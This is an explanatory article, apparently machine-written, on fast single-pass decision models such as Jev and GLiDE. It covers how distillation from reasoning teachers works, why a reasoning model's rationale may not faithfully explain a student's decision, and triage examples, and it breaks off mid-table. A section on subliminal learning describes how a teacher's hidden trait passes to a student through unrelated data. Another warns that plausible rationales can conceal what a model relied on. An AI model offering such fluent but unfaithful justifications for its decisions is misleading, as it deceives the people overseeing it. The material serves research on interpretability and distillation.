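# Explaining a Fast Model's Decisions with a Reasoning Model's Justifications

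## Fast decision models and the reasons they do not give

A decision model is an AI model that chooses among answers fixed in advance and returns a probability for each one, without writing any text. Developers build these models into software that must repeatedly make small judgements, such as whether an email is spam, which team should get a support ticket, or which tool an AI agent should call next. Vendors also sell them as System One models. The name comes from psychology, where System 1 stands for fast, automatic judgement and System 2 for slow, deliberate reasoning. Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made this contrast popular. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) uses the name only as an analogy and does not claim that these networks work like a human mind.

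A fast decision model returns probabilities in a fraction of a second, without giving reasons. The lack of reasons hardly matters for a support ticket, but it matters much more when the decision is about a patient or a job applicant. Some developers have trained their fast models on the answers of slower models that reason in writing, so an obvious remedy is to ask the slower model for the missing reasons.

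### What goes in and what comes out

*SO-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for decision models, defines a request as a triple $x = (s, q, \mathcal{C})$. The state $s$ is the information about the case, which can be free text, a structured record, retrieved passages or the history of an interaction. The question $q$ specifies what to decide, and the set $\mathcal{C} = \{c_1, \dots, c_K\}$ lists the allowed answers with their descriptions. The model returns a non-negative number $p(c_k \mid x)$ for each answer, and these numbers add up to 1. The decision is normally the answer with the largest number.

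This definition does not specify how the developer trained the model or whether its probabilities are reliable. *System One Models for Wireless Decision-Making* (2026) points out that a model can return well-formed probabilities and still be systematically overconfident.

The best-known decision model is Jev, which the San Francisco company TypeSafe AI opened for early access on 15 September 2026. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to Jev lists three types of question. A Choice picks one option from a list, a Score places the case on a scale the developer describes, and a Noul (short for Bernoulli, after the probability distribution for yes-or-no events) gives the probability that a statement is true. Jev 1.14 later added a fourth type, which locates things in images.

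Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) shows a recorded call with all three. The state was a support ticket from a customer whose payout had bounced for the third time in a week and who had to pay two contractors by Friday.

| Type | Question about the ticket | Jev's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Which team should handle this ticket? | billing, 0.97 |
| Noul | Does the customer need a reply today? | yes, 0.89 |
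| Score | How frustrated is the customer? | "Frustrated", 0.66; expected level 2.34 |
| Noul | Is the customer asking for a refund? | no, 0.93 |

The expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by their probabilities. If the four levels from "Calm" to "Angry" are numbered 0 to 3, a probability of 0.66 on level 2 and 0.34 on level 3 gives 2.34. Jev took 0.45 seconds in total for the four answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google language model that got the same questions as ordinary text, took 1.38 seconds and wrote a short list that a program would still have to parse.

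Jev evaluates each question separately, so its answer about the refund cannot draw on its answer about the customer's mood. TypeSafe AI recommends asking "gut-check" questions, which a knowledgeable person could settle in a few seconds, and having developers split anything harder into parts and combine the answers in their own code. Anyone reading that code can see how much weight each part carried, which recovers some of the reasons for the decision. But Jev still answers each part with only a number and doesn't explain how it got there.

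### One forward pass and a chain of thought

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one forward pass the input runs once through all the layers of the network, and at the end the network gives a score to every token that could come next. To write a sentence, the software picks a token, adds it to the input and runs the network again. Roitman puts this as a product with one factor for each token. Written out for an answer made of the tokens $w_1$ to $w_T$, it is

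$$P(w_1, \dots, w_T \mid x) = P(w_1 \mid x) \cdot P(w_2 \mid x, w_1) \cdots P(w_T \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{T-1}),$$

so each token depends on the input $x$ and on all the tokens before it. An answer of $T$ tokens therefore costs $T$ passes.

A decision model stops after a single pass. In a common design, the software labels each allowed answer with a letter or a short code, reads the network's scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for those codes alone, and converts them into probabilities:

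$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{K} e^{z_\ell}}.$$

*GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of decision models of this kind. The paper's main version has 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and takes a median of 92.9 milliseconds per decision on one graphics processor.

A reasoning model makes many more passes, writing out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers call these steps its chain of thought. Each step becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the model can work out a partial result and use it later. This greatly improves accuracy on some tasks. *Large Decision Models* (2026) compared the two methods in the same networks. On date arithmetic, comparisons of amounts and legal deadlines, the single-pass answers were right 56–66% of the time, and the answers after written reasoning were right 98–100% of the time.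 The single-pass mistakes were near misses, off by one day or a few dollars.

*What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) tests whether a network trained to reason still does so silently when it has only one pass. The researchers trained Kev, an open imitation of Jev, once from a plain language model and once from a version of that model that thinks before answering. The reasoning version did not close the gap on questions that need several steps, and it did worse on one set of items. They conclude that a one-pass model does not use the reasoning its underlying network has learned. Accuracy scores are indirect evidence about what happens inside a network, but the result makes it risky to assume that a fast model goes through the same steps as a related reasoning model without writing them down.

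### The market around Jev

*Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) reports response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds and a price of $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output. Almeida, a co-founder of TypeSafe, calls the training method reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good outputs. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives an 80% probability are correct.

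Jev seems to reach that goal only in part. Allahyar and colleagues report that on the Hugging Face Decision Index, a public leaderboard with hidden test questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy averages 8.0% for Jev 1.14 and 2.0% for their own model. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a study of decision models on legal questions, cites earlier work in which Jev's confidence stayed high even when the input contained nothing relevant to the answer. A high probability therefore does not indicate that the model found good grounds in the case.

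Rivals followed within weeks. Le Fil IA's *20 alternatives à Jev* (2026) counted at least twenty by mid-October, including Clef from Cloudflare, the Decisions API from OpenAI and a model from Perplexity. Smith's *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (2026) reports that Microsoft built its rival, Microsoft-Decision-1, by further training an open language model, Qwen3.5-9B. By 22 October, the Hugging Face leaderboard ranked 225 models.

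Fast classifiers are much older than this product class. Spam filters have returned a label and a score for decades, and since Google released the language model BERT in 2018, developers have fine-tuned networks like it to sort text in a single pass. These older models are still hard to beat on the tasks they were trained for. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) cites a comparison in which DeBERTa, a successor of BERT, was the most accurate model on almost every labelled benchmark after fine-tuning on each task. Jev and its rivals are more general, because a developer can write a new question in plain words and get an answer without first collecting labelled examples.

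### A decision in the emergency department

Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, found this generality useful but was uncomfortable that Jev gives no reasons. A developer can at least ask an ordinary language model to justify its answer, he writes, though the justification may not be accurate. Jev returns only a number, so if it marks a message as spam, nobody learns which signals in the message led to that decision. Willison hoped that nobody would use Jev to rank job applicants, because the number could hide all sorts of bias. By October the recruitment company Jack & Jill was doing something close to that. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), it has Jev score 6,000 candidates for each open role, passes the top 2,000 on to a second model, and drops the other 4,000 based on their scores.

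For example, a nurse in an emergency department types a short note saying that a new patient arrived by ambulance with sudden facial droop and slurred speech. A decision model receives the note, the question "How soon does this patient need to be seen?" and three allowed answers, "immediate", "urgent" and "can wait". It returns 0.94 for "immediate".

The case is invented, but the set-up is realistic. In *MedJev*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) gave an open decision model real triage records (triage is the sorting of patients by urgency) and asked it whether each visit would end in hospital admission. The records contained age, sex, race, means of arrival, vital signs, a pain score and the main complaint. Given one patient who was later admitted and one who was not, the model ranked the admitted patient higher about 75% of the time, compared with 81% for a conventional model trained on local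 records. The input to a model of this kind can therefore include whether the patient came by ambulance, and the model could well have learned to rely on that.

The decision is a good one, because sudden facial droop and slurred speech are classic signs of a stroke, where every minute of delay matters. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) describes the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level triage scale. Level 1 is for patients who need a life-saving intervention at once, and level 2 is for those in a high-risk situation that could deteriorate rapidly. The patient in the note would probably be assigned level 2, and "immediate" in the example covers both levels.

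Suppose a reasoning model reads the same note and writes, "Facial droop and slurred speech of sudden onset suggest a stroke. Treatment is time-critical, so the patient should be seen immediately." How useful this justification is depends on who reads it.

The nurse has to act within seconds and mainly wants to know whether "immediate" is right. She can check the two sentences against the patient. If they fit what she sees, they are useful to her, even if the fast model reached its answer in a quite different way.

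The patient or his family are more likely to ask whether the treatment was fair. They may want to know whether the answer would have been the same if a neighbour had driven him to the hospital, and whether his race played a part. Neither point appears in the two sentences, which might mean that neither mattered or only that nothing prompted the reasoning model to mention them.

The engineer who maintains the system cares about how it will handle the next thousand notes. If the fast model relied on the droop and the speech, it will probably do well on other strokes. If it relied mostly on the ambulance, it will eventually send a walk-in stroke patient to the waiting room, and the two-sentence rationale will have hidden the fault. She needs to know what the decision actually depended on, and a rationale can be medically sound without showing that.

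People show the same mismatch between their decisions and the reasons they give. Roitman cites the psychologists Wason and Evans, whose subjects solved a logic puzzle and then explained their choices. The subjects had often reacted quickly to surface features of the puzzle but gave other reasons for their choices.

### Where the reasoning model stands

How much readers can trust a reasoning model's account of a fast model may depend on how the two models are related. There are three cases to distinguish.

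In one case, the fast model is a student trained to reproduce the outputs of a separate reasoning model, its teacher. This kind of training is called distillation. GLiDE comes close to this case, since its training targets included the probabilities that a reasoning model gave after it had finished thinking. But the 27-billion-parameter GLiDE started from the reasoning teacher's weights (the learned values of its parameters) and later learned from several other models as well, and the four smaller versions learned from the large one. Someone who wants the teacher's reasons for a small GLiDE model's decision therefore has to decide which of these models to treat as the teacher.

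In other systems, the teacher and the student are the same network. *General Decision Models* (2026) describes a method in which a model reasons to an answer and then learns to give the same probabilities without reasoning first. The two roles differ only in whether a chain of thought comes before the answer, although the training changes the network. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) uses the same weights for both roles. Its AutoThink models answer directly when they are confident and reason first when they are not. A confident decision therefore has no chain of thought, and a developer who asks for one afterwards starts a new computation in the same network.

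In the remaining case, a company sends its notes to a fast model with no known reasoning teacher and asks an unrelated reasoning model to explain the decisions. Jev is one such fast model. TypeSafe describes its training as reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions, and *Commit or Abstain?* reports that its architecture and training remain proprietary. These descriptions give no reason to assume that Jev is a distilled student or that a teacher's chain of thought lies behind its answers. An outside explainer has only the note, the question, the returned probabilities and whatever it can learn by sending Jev more notes.

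In each of these situations, a reasoning model can write two fluent sentences about the stroke patient that the nurse will probably find convincing. Can any of these models give reasons that are also true of the fast model, so that the engineer could rely on them?

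## What distillation passes from a reasoning teacher to a fast student

A student distilled from a reasoning teacher can learn only from what its developers give it to match, so it may not learn the reasons the teacher writes out. For GLiDE and for the SII-Decision models described below, the developers gave the student a probability for each allowed answer. The chain of thought helped produce those probabilities, but the developers left it out of what the student had to match.

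### How GLiDE's training drops the text

Allahyar and colleagues began by building the reasoning teacher. They generated chains of thought for a set of training questions, kept about 6,400 that ended in the correct answer, and trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen language model on them. This model then reasoned through roughly 135,000 further questions. The researchers recorded the probabilities it gave to the answers after reasoning, and trained it to give the same probabilities without generating a chain of thought. The finished teacher can answer directly or after reasoning.

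The researchers then converted the teacher into a decision model. In an ordinary language model, each token can draw only on the tokens before it. They lifted this restriction in 16 of the network's 64 layers, so that the case, the question and the answers can draw on one another. They also replaced the output layer, which scored about 248,000 tokens, with one that scores 255 answer codes. The converted model can no longer write text, because writing depends on the restriction. GLiDE therefore can't explain its decisions, and any rationale for them has to come from another model.

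This converted network is the student. For each training question $x$ it receives the correct answer $y$ and a soft target $q$, which is a probability for every allowed answer. Write $q_{\text{direct}}$ for the teacher's probabilities without reasoning and $q_{\text{think}}$ for its probabilities afterwards. The target is

$$q = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}\,(q_{\text{think}} + q_{\text{direct}}) & \text{if the largest probability in } q_{\text{direct}} \text{ is below } 0.8, \\ q_{\text{direct}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

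The reasoning therefore affects the target only if the teacher was less than 80% sure without it. Suppose the training questions had included the note about the stroke patient, and the teacher had directly given "immediate" a probability of 0.94. The target would have been the direct answer, and even an excellent chain of thought about strokes would not have affected it.

Training then adjusts the student to reduce a number called the loss:

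$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha \log p(y \mid x) + (1-\alpha)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k},$$

with $\alpha = 0.3$. Here $p$ stands for the student's probabilities. The first term is the cross-entropy with the correct answer, which shrinks as the student gives that answer a higher probability. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the target and is zero when they match. The chain of thought appears in neither term.

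### One case with three answers

Another invented patient is a 70-year-old woman who walks into the emergency department with nausea, tiredness and an aching jaw. The teacher initially leans towards "urgent". It then reasons that jaw pain with nausea can be a sign of a heart attack, and changes its answer to "immediate", which is the correct answer in the training data.

| Probabilities | Immediate | Urgent | Can wait |
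|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher without reasoning | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Teacher after reasoning | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Soft target | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Student before this training step | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Student at the lowest possible loss | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The teacher's direct confidence is 0.50, which is below 0.8, so the soft target is the average of the first two rows. With natural logarithms, the student's loss is

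$$0.3 \times 1.204 + 0.7 \times 0.090 \approx 0.42.$$

Apart from a constant, the two terms of the loss add up to a single cross-entropy with a blended target $t$. This blend gives 30% of the weight to the correct answer and 70% to the soft target:

$$t = 0.3 \times (1, 0, 0) + 0.7 \times (0.50, 0.38, 0.12) = (0.65,\ 0.266,\ 0.084).$$

The loss is lowest, at about 0.16, when the student's probabilities equal $t$. The slope of the loss with respect to each answer's score is $p_k - t_k$, here $-0.35$, $+0.234$ and $+0.116$, so training raises the score for "immediate" and lowers the other two.

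The teacher's reasoning affects this update only through those three numbers. If the teacher had instead written that older patients with vague complaints are often seriously ill, and had arrived at the same probabilities, the update would have been identical. The student could also lower its loss in different ways, such as by learning something about jaw pain or by learning that patients over 65 usually get "immediate" in the training data. A good match between the outputs therefore doesn't show that the reasons match.

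Soft targets carry more information than a correct answer alone. In this case, they show that "urgent" is a reasonable second choice and "can wait" is not. Allahyar and colleagues trained on 125,000 examples with and without soft targets. Accuracy on held-out questions was 89.16% with them and 88.38% without, a difference small enough to come from chance variation between training runs.

In the later stages, GLiDE's training targets were further removed from any chain of thought. The last stage used 374,720 questions and pooled its targets from several teachers, including existing single-pass decision models and an earlier version of GLiDE. When the pooled answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with a target built around the correct one. The smaller GLiDE models trained on 3.4 million questions, and their immediate teacher was the large GLiDE, which cannot generate text.

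### A model that learns from its own reasoning

*General Decision Models* uses a method called Reasoning-to-Readout Self-Distillation, in which the network is its own teacher. For each training question, the network writes two independent chains of thought. The software discards the answer written after each chain, adds a fixed phrase that prompts for an answer letter, and records the probability the network gives each letter. The average of the two sets of probabilities, $\bar q$, becomes the training target for the network's immediate answer.

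For a multiple-choice question, and leaving out the weights that balance different question types, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k \bar q_k \log p_k + \kappa\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p), \qquad \kappa = 0.05,$$

where $p_0$ is what the network answered without reasoning before this training began. The second term discourages the student from forgetting what it already knew. Correct answers play no part in the target, so the student learns the teacher's errors along with its successes. And if the two chains reach the same answer through different arguments, their average preserves no trace of the difference.

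The researchers applied this method to two Qwen models and called the results SII-Decision-4B and SII-Decision-27B. They tested both models on JEVal, a benchmark of decision questions made from 36 existing datasets. The accuracies below are for JEVal's 10,938 multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

| Original network | Without reasoning | After reasoning | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.37% | 70.73% | 71.92% |
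| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.81% | 79.49% | 79.24% |

On average, the larger student scores within a quarter of a point of its reasoning version, and it answers a typical question in about 0.11 seconds. It keeps most of the improvement that reasoning brings on tasks such as recognising what a customer wants or which emotion a message expresses, but only a quarter or less on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two benchmarks of difficult academic questions.

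The researchers think distillation passes on the weighing of options but not intermediate computation. A chain of thought for recognising an emotion mostly compares the evidence for each label, and a single set of probabilities can express the result. Arithmetic in several steps needs partial results that a single pass does not reproduce. This interpretation rests on accuracy scores alone, but it fits the near misses that *Large Decision Models* found in single-pass arithmetic. It is also a reason to be careful with some of the teacher's rationales. If the teacher calculates a dose step by step from a child's weight and the student picks the same dose, the calculation is a doubtful explanation of the student's choice.

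### Students that train on the written reasons

Developers could also give the student the reasoning text. Work from 2024 had already tried training with and without it. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu and colleagues trained models on only the final answers that reasoning produced. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace trained small language models on rationales and varied where the rationale appeared. The rationales came from a larger model that was shown the correct answer.

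Wadhwa and colleagues tested one of their students, the early language model GPT-2, on common-sense questions. It got 63.1% right after training on answers alone, 67.2% with the rationale before the answer, and 70.9% with the rationale after it. The last version gives its answer first, so it writes no reasoning before it decides. They then shuffled the words of each rationale into nonsense. Accuracy fell to 34.6% when the nonsense came before the answer, but was still 69.6% when it came after. The student trained with the rationale after the answer had evidently gained from the words in the rationales without needing them to form an argument.

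Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation*, built a classifier on a similar principle. They gave one network two output parts, or heads. The classification head reads the network's internal state at the last token of the input and returns a score for each class. The reasoning head predicts text, and it trains on a sequence made of the input, a rationale from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the correct label. The total loss is a weighted sum,

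$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{reason}},$$

where the first term penalises wrong classifications and the second penalises wrong predictions of the next token. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with GLiDE's.) Both weights were 1 for three of the four networks tested.

After training, the developers switch off the reasoning head. The classifier then handles 96 to 142 times as many questions per second as the same networks do when they write a chain of thought. Its average scores on seven language-understanding tasks were 0.65% to 5.47% higher than those of ordinary classifiers built on the same networks.

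In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the content of the rationales mattered. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 81.57 with matching rationales, 78.44 with labels alone, and 65.06 when each input came with a mismatched rationale. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the drop with mismatched rationales is large. Wadhwa and colleagues found that shuffled words work almost as well as whole sentences, but they kept each rationale's words with its own question. A likely explanation for both results is that the student learns which concepts connect a case to its answer, whether or not it learns the argument.

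Training on the rationale changes the student's weights in this design, so the student may learn more of the teacher's reasoning than in GLiDE. But the classification head uses a position before the rationale begins, and later tokens in this network cannot affect earlier ones. The two losses are added together, and neither rewards the classifier for relying on the facts that the rationale mentions. A developer who switched the reasoning head back on would probably get fluent text in the teacher's style, with no guarantee that it described the classifier's decision. Linking the rationale to the decision requires a different kind of training that also matches the evidence used.

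### Equal accuracy and agreement

SII-Decision-27B and its reasoning version score almost the same on JEVal, but this does not mean that they give the same answers. The student is wrong on 20.76% of the questions and the reasoning version on 20.51%. If they never erred on the same question, they would disagree on 41.27% of the benchmark and agree only where both were right:

$$0.7924 + 0.7949 - 1 = 0.5873.$$

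Two models with these scores could therefore give the same answer on anywhere from about 59% to 99.75% of the questions. If their errors were statistically independent, both would be right on 63% and both wrong on about 4%, so they would agree on between 63% and 67%, depending on how often they chose the same wrong answer.

The true figure is very likely higher, because some questions are hard for both and the student trained on the teacher's answers. But the two cannot be right on exactly the same questions. The student falls behind on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, so it must recover those points by correctly answering questions that the reasoning version gets wrong. The smaller student outscores its reasoning version, which a perfect copy could not do, although part of that lead may come from unusable written answers, which JEVal counts as errors.

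The teacher's reasons can fail to explain the student's decision when the two models disagree about a patient. If the teacher solves the case afresh, it will justify its own decision instead of the student's.

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured how often students agree with their teachers, mainly in image classifiers. On the simple task of recognising handwritten digits, the student agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, the best student they found agreed with its teacher, a group of five networks, on only 86%. Students can disagree with their teachers even when both are the same size. When a single small network was distilled into another of identical design, the two agreed on only about 77% of test images.

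The identical student had enough capacity to copy its teacher perfectly, but training did not produce a perfect copy. Even on the training images, the student agreed with the teacher on just 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a blend of random weights and the teacher's weights. Agreement rose to nearly 100% when the teacher's weights made up at least 37.5% of the blend.

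GLiDE 27B and the SII-Decision students start from their teacher's weights, but that alone does not make them near-perfect copies. In the image experiment, the teacher's weights already solved the student's task because both models saw the same input. A decision model, however, has to answer without the chain of thought its teacher had. With the same weights, Qwen3.8-27B scores 79.49% after reasoning and 73.81% without it.

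Newer studies also find incomplete agreement. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that students with the same design as their teacher never reached 100% agreement with it. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Some small students agreed with a 14-billion-parameter teacher on 94.5% of answers in one set of arithmetic problems and 89.1% in another. Across the mathematical tasks, though, students that agreed more with their teachers were not generally more accurate.

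Ramesh and colleagues also compared the written solutions of teachers and students, and again found little relation between a student's accuracy and how closely its solutions resembled the teacher's. Their main measure counted overlapping words, which is a crude way to compare reasoning, but a measure of similarity in meaning gave almost the same results. Even this rough comparison is impossible for a decision model, because it writes no solution.

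### Inherited mistakes

Agreement on correct answers is weak evidence that a student has learned anything specific to its teacher. Two competent doctors who have never met will agree about most patients. Stanton and colleagues trained students on a different teacher and found that these students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

Shared mistakes are more telling, and distillation seems to pass them on. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) studied networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in high-energy collisions. In all 30 teacher-student pairs, the distilled student repeated more of the teacher's mistakes than the same network did when trained without a teacher. On some jets, the network did better than the teacher when trained alone, but distillation pulled it towards the teacher's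 errors. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found a similar pattern in small language models that predict the next character in Shakespeare. Distillation increased agreement with the teacher much more on wrong predictions than on right ones.

So a triage student may well inherit its teacher's tendency to underrate patients who walk in. It may also acquire faults the teacher lacked. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that compressing a model can change its fairness and social biases in ways ordinary performance scores do not reveal. For reasons like these, *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that developers should not take a preserved benchmark score as enough evidence that distillation worked.

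### Traits that the training data never states

Unlike a teacher's mistakes, which are visible in its answers, some of its traits can pass to a student through data that appear unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this effect, known as subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct a teacher to be obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then train a student on the numbers alone. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "cat". Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also produced it in an open Qwen model.

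Schrodi and colleagues later traced the effect to a few positions in the data where teachers with different traits would have predicted different tokens, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). Leaving those positions out of the training mostly removed the effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the effect to a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to a network's internal activity that pushes its behaviour in one direction. When the researchers removed the student's vector, nearly all of the effect disappeared. When they trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher steered towards cats, it named cats about 20 times as often as the original model.

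The trait a student acquires may not exactly match its teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often became more likely to show related traits as well.

It is unclear how far this applies to decision models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model, as they do in SII-Decision and GLiDE 27B. But in the cat experiments, the student picked up the trait from generated text, whereas these students learn from probabilities over a handful of answers. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones fixed. If that is right, GLiDE's later stages should be less prone to it, because they update all the weights.

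If a triage student picked up a preference in this way, the engineer could read every training example and every chain of thought without finding it. She would have to look for it in the student's own decisions.

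## Justification, explanation and faithfulness

An engineer searching a student's decisions for a hidden preference wants an explanation of those decisions. A medical argument for treating the stroke patient at once is a justification, and it could be correct regardless of what the student had learned. People use the word "reason" for both, so they can easily mistake a sound argument about a patient for information about a model.

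### Four terms

A justification is a set of reasons to think a decision is correct. For the stroke patient, these reasons are his symptoms and the danger of delay. A doctor can judge them without knowing which model made the decision, or whether any model did.

An explanation is an account of what a particular model's decision actually depended on. Dependence is a matter of what the model would have done with a different input. Write $D(x)$ for the model's answer to the note $x$, and $x'$ for the same note with one fact changed. If

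$$D(x') \neq D(x),$$

then the decision depended on that fact, at least relative to whatever replaced it. The replacement matters: changing "by ambulance" to "on foot" might turn "immediate" into "urgent", while changing it to "by police car" might not. A fact can also matter to a degree. Removing it may lower the probability of "immediate" from 0.94 to 0.80 and leave the answer as it was.

A rationale is text offered as the reasons for a decision. It is plausible if readers find it convincing, and faithful if it correctly reports what the decision depended on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urge researchers to distinguish the two. One of their examples is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then comments on another model's decisions. Its training favours text that people would accept, but does nothing to make that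 text true of the other model. They also imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a rationale that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful rationale may be the worst case in that setting, because it has legal consequences.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human raters cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful rationale would not need one. If a hospital asks ten stroke specialists to grade a reasoning model's rationales, the grades measure plausibility, however expert the specialists are.

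"Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" defines faithfulness as accuracy about the model's "reasoning process", and notes that researchers have not agreed on what such a process is. Many published tests rely on what the paper calls the Model Assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. This assumption is doubtful. Suppose two programs both answer "immediate" if a note mentions facial droop or an ambulance. One looks for the droop first and stops if it finds it, and the other looks for the ambulance first. They give the same answer for every note, but they go through different steps for the stroke patient.

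Defining an explanation by what the answer depends on avoids this problem. The same edits change both programs' answers, so one explanation is true of both. The explanation omits the order of the steps, which the engineer usually doesn't need. But agreement on every possible note is a much stronger condition than agreement on a benchmark. A teacher and a student could agree on a thousand test notes and still disagree about a stroke patient who walks in, if none of those notes described such a patient.

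Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against judging explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation short enough to read simplifies the model, so a determined critic will find inputs for which it is wrong. They would prefer researchers to measure how faithful explanations are for particular models, tasks or kinds of input. For example, "the ambulance mattered" might describe a model's decisions accurately for adults with neurological symptoms but poorly for feverish children.

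### Where the definitions come under strain

Suppose the model correctly answered "immediate" for the stroke patient, but only because the note ended with the initials K.L. In last year's training records, K.L. staffed the resuscitation room, where almost everyone needed immediate care. She has since moved to the front desk, so her initials no longer indicate anything about a patient.

| Rationale for "immediate" | Supports the answer? | Plausible? | Faithful? |
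|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden facial droop and slurred speech suggest a stroke. | yes | yes | no |
| The patient came by ambulance. | weakly | fairly | no |
| The note ends with the initials K.L. | no | no | yes |

The decision has a good justification, but the model did not decide on that basis. Donald Davidson similarly argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without having done it for that reason. The ambulance is a less clear-cut cue than the initials, because sicker patients do come by ambulance more often. A model that relied on it would have learned a real pattern in emergency departments, but would still misjudge a sick patient whose neighbour drove him.

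Trouble of another kind arises if a note contains two facts and either would have been enough. The two small programs above behave like this:

| Facial droop in the note | Ambulance in the note | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | immediate |
| no | yes | immediate |
| yes | no | immediate |
| no | no | can wait |

For the stroke patient, changing either fact alone leaves the answer at "immediate". The single-edit test therefore implies that the decision depended on neither, which cannot be right. The same problem arises in law when two fires, each big enough to destroy a house, reach it together. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed in 1985 to count a factor as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. For a model, this means that a decision depended on a fact if removing it changes the answer, either on its own or once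 other facts are also removed from the note. Both the droop and the ambulance pass this test.

A rationale that mentions only the droop is therefore true but incomplete, and how much the omission matters depends on the reader. The family can correctly conclude from it that a walk-in patient with the same symptoms would have got the same answer. The engineer also needs to know about the ambulance, because this program would prioritise a patient with a sprained ankle who arrived in one. The case also conflicts with what Jacovi and Goldberg call the Linearity Assumption, that the parts of an input contribute independently. Heat maps, which colour each word by its importance, rely on this assumption.

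Wrong decisions can have good-sounding defences. If the student answers "can wait" for the 70-year-old woman with nausea, tiredness and an aching jaw, a reasoning model could write that she walked in, reports no chest pain and has only vague symptoms, so sicker patients should go first. Each point counts a little in favour of waiting, but together they do not justify the decision, because the possibility of a heart attack outweighs them.

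The defence might still be faithful. If the student did rely on the absence of chest pain, the engineer now knows what to fix. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want evaluators to treat explanations of wrong and right predictions alike, and not to score them against human answers. A doctor who marked the important words in this note would choose "jaw" and "nausea". An explanation that correctly reported that the student neglected those words would get a low score if it were compared with the doctor's choice.

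A very simple student model may not have reasons at all. Suppose it gives 3 points for the word "droop", 2 for "slurred" and 1 for "ambulance", and answers "immediate" at 4 points or more. These weights and the threshold completely explain every decision it makes. Many philosophers would say that it has no reasons, because having a reason involves recognising that something counts in favour of an answer, and a program that adds up points for words recognises nothing. If they are right, the definition of an explanation still applies, because it requires only dependencies, but a faithful rationale has to be worded more carefully. "The answer depended on the words 'droop' and 'slurred'" is acceptable, but "the model suspected a stroke" is an overstatement.

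An engineer can test for that difference by replacing "facial droop" with "one side of his face is sagging". The keyword counter's score falls from 6 points to 3 and its answer changes, while a model that responded to the medical meaning would give the same answer. Large decision models presumably fall between the keyword counter and a doctor, and their position may vary from one question to the next. Anyone who explains a model's decision in a doctor's vocabulary is assuming that the model responds to the case much as a doctor would.

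### The evidence that an explanation needs

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) separates three claims that researchers tend to conflate. It is about language models that predict and explain people's choices, so the application to triage below is an analogy.

| Claim about the explainer | Evidence that supports it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts the student's decisions. | It is right about the student's answers to new notes. | Why the student gives those answers |
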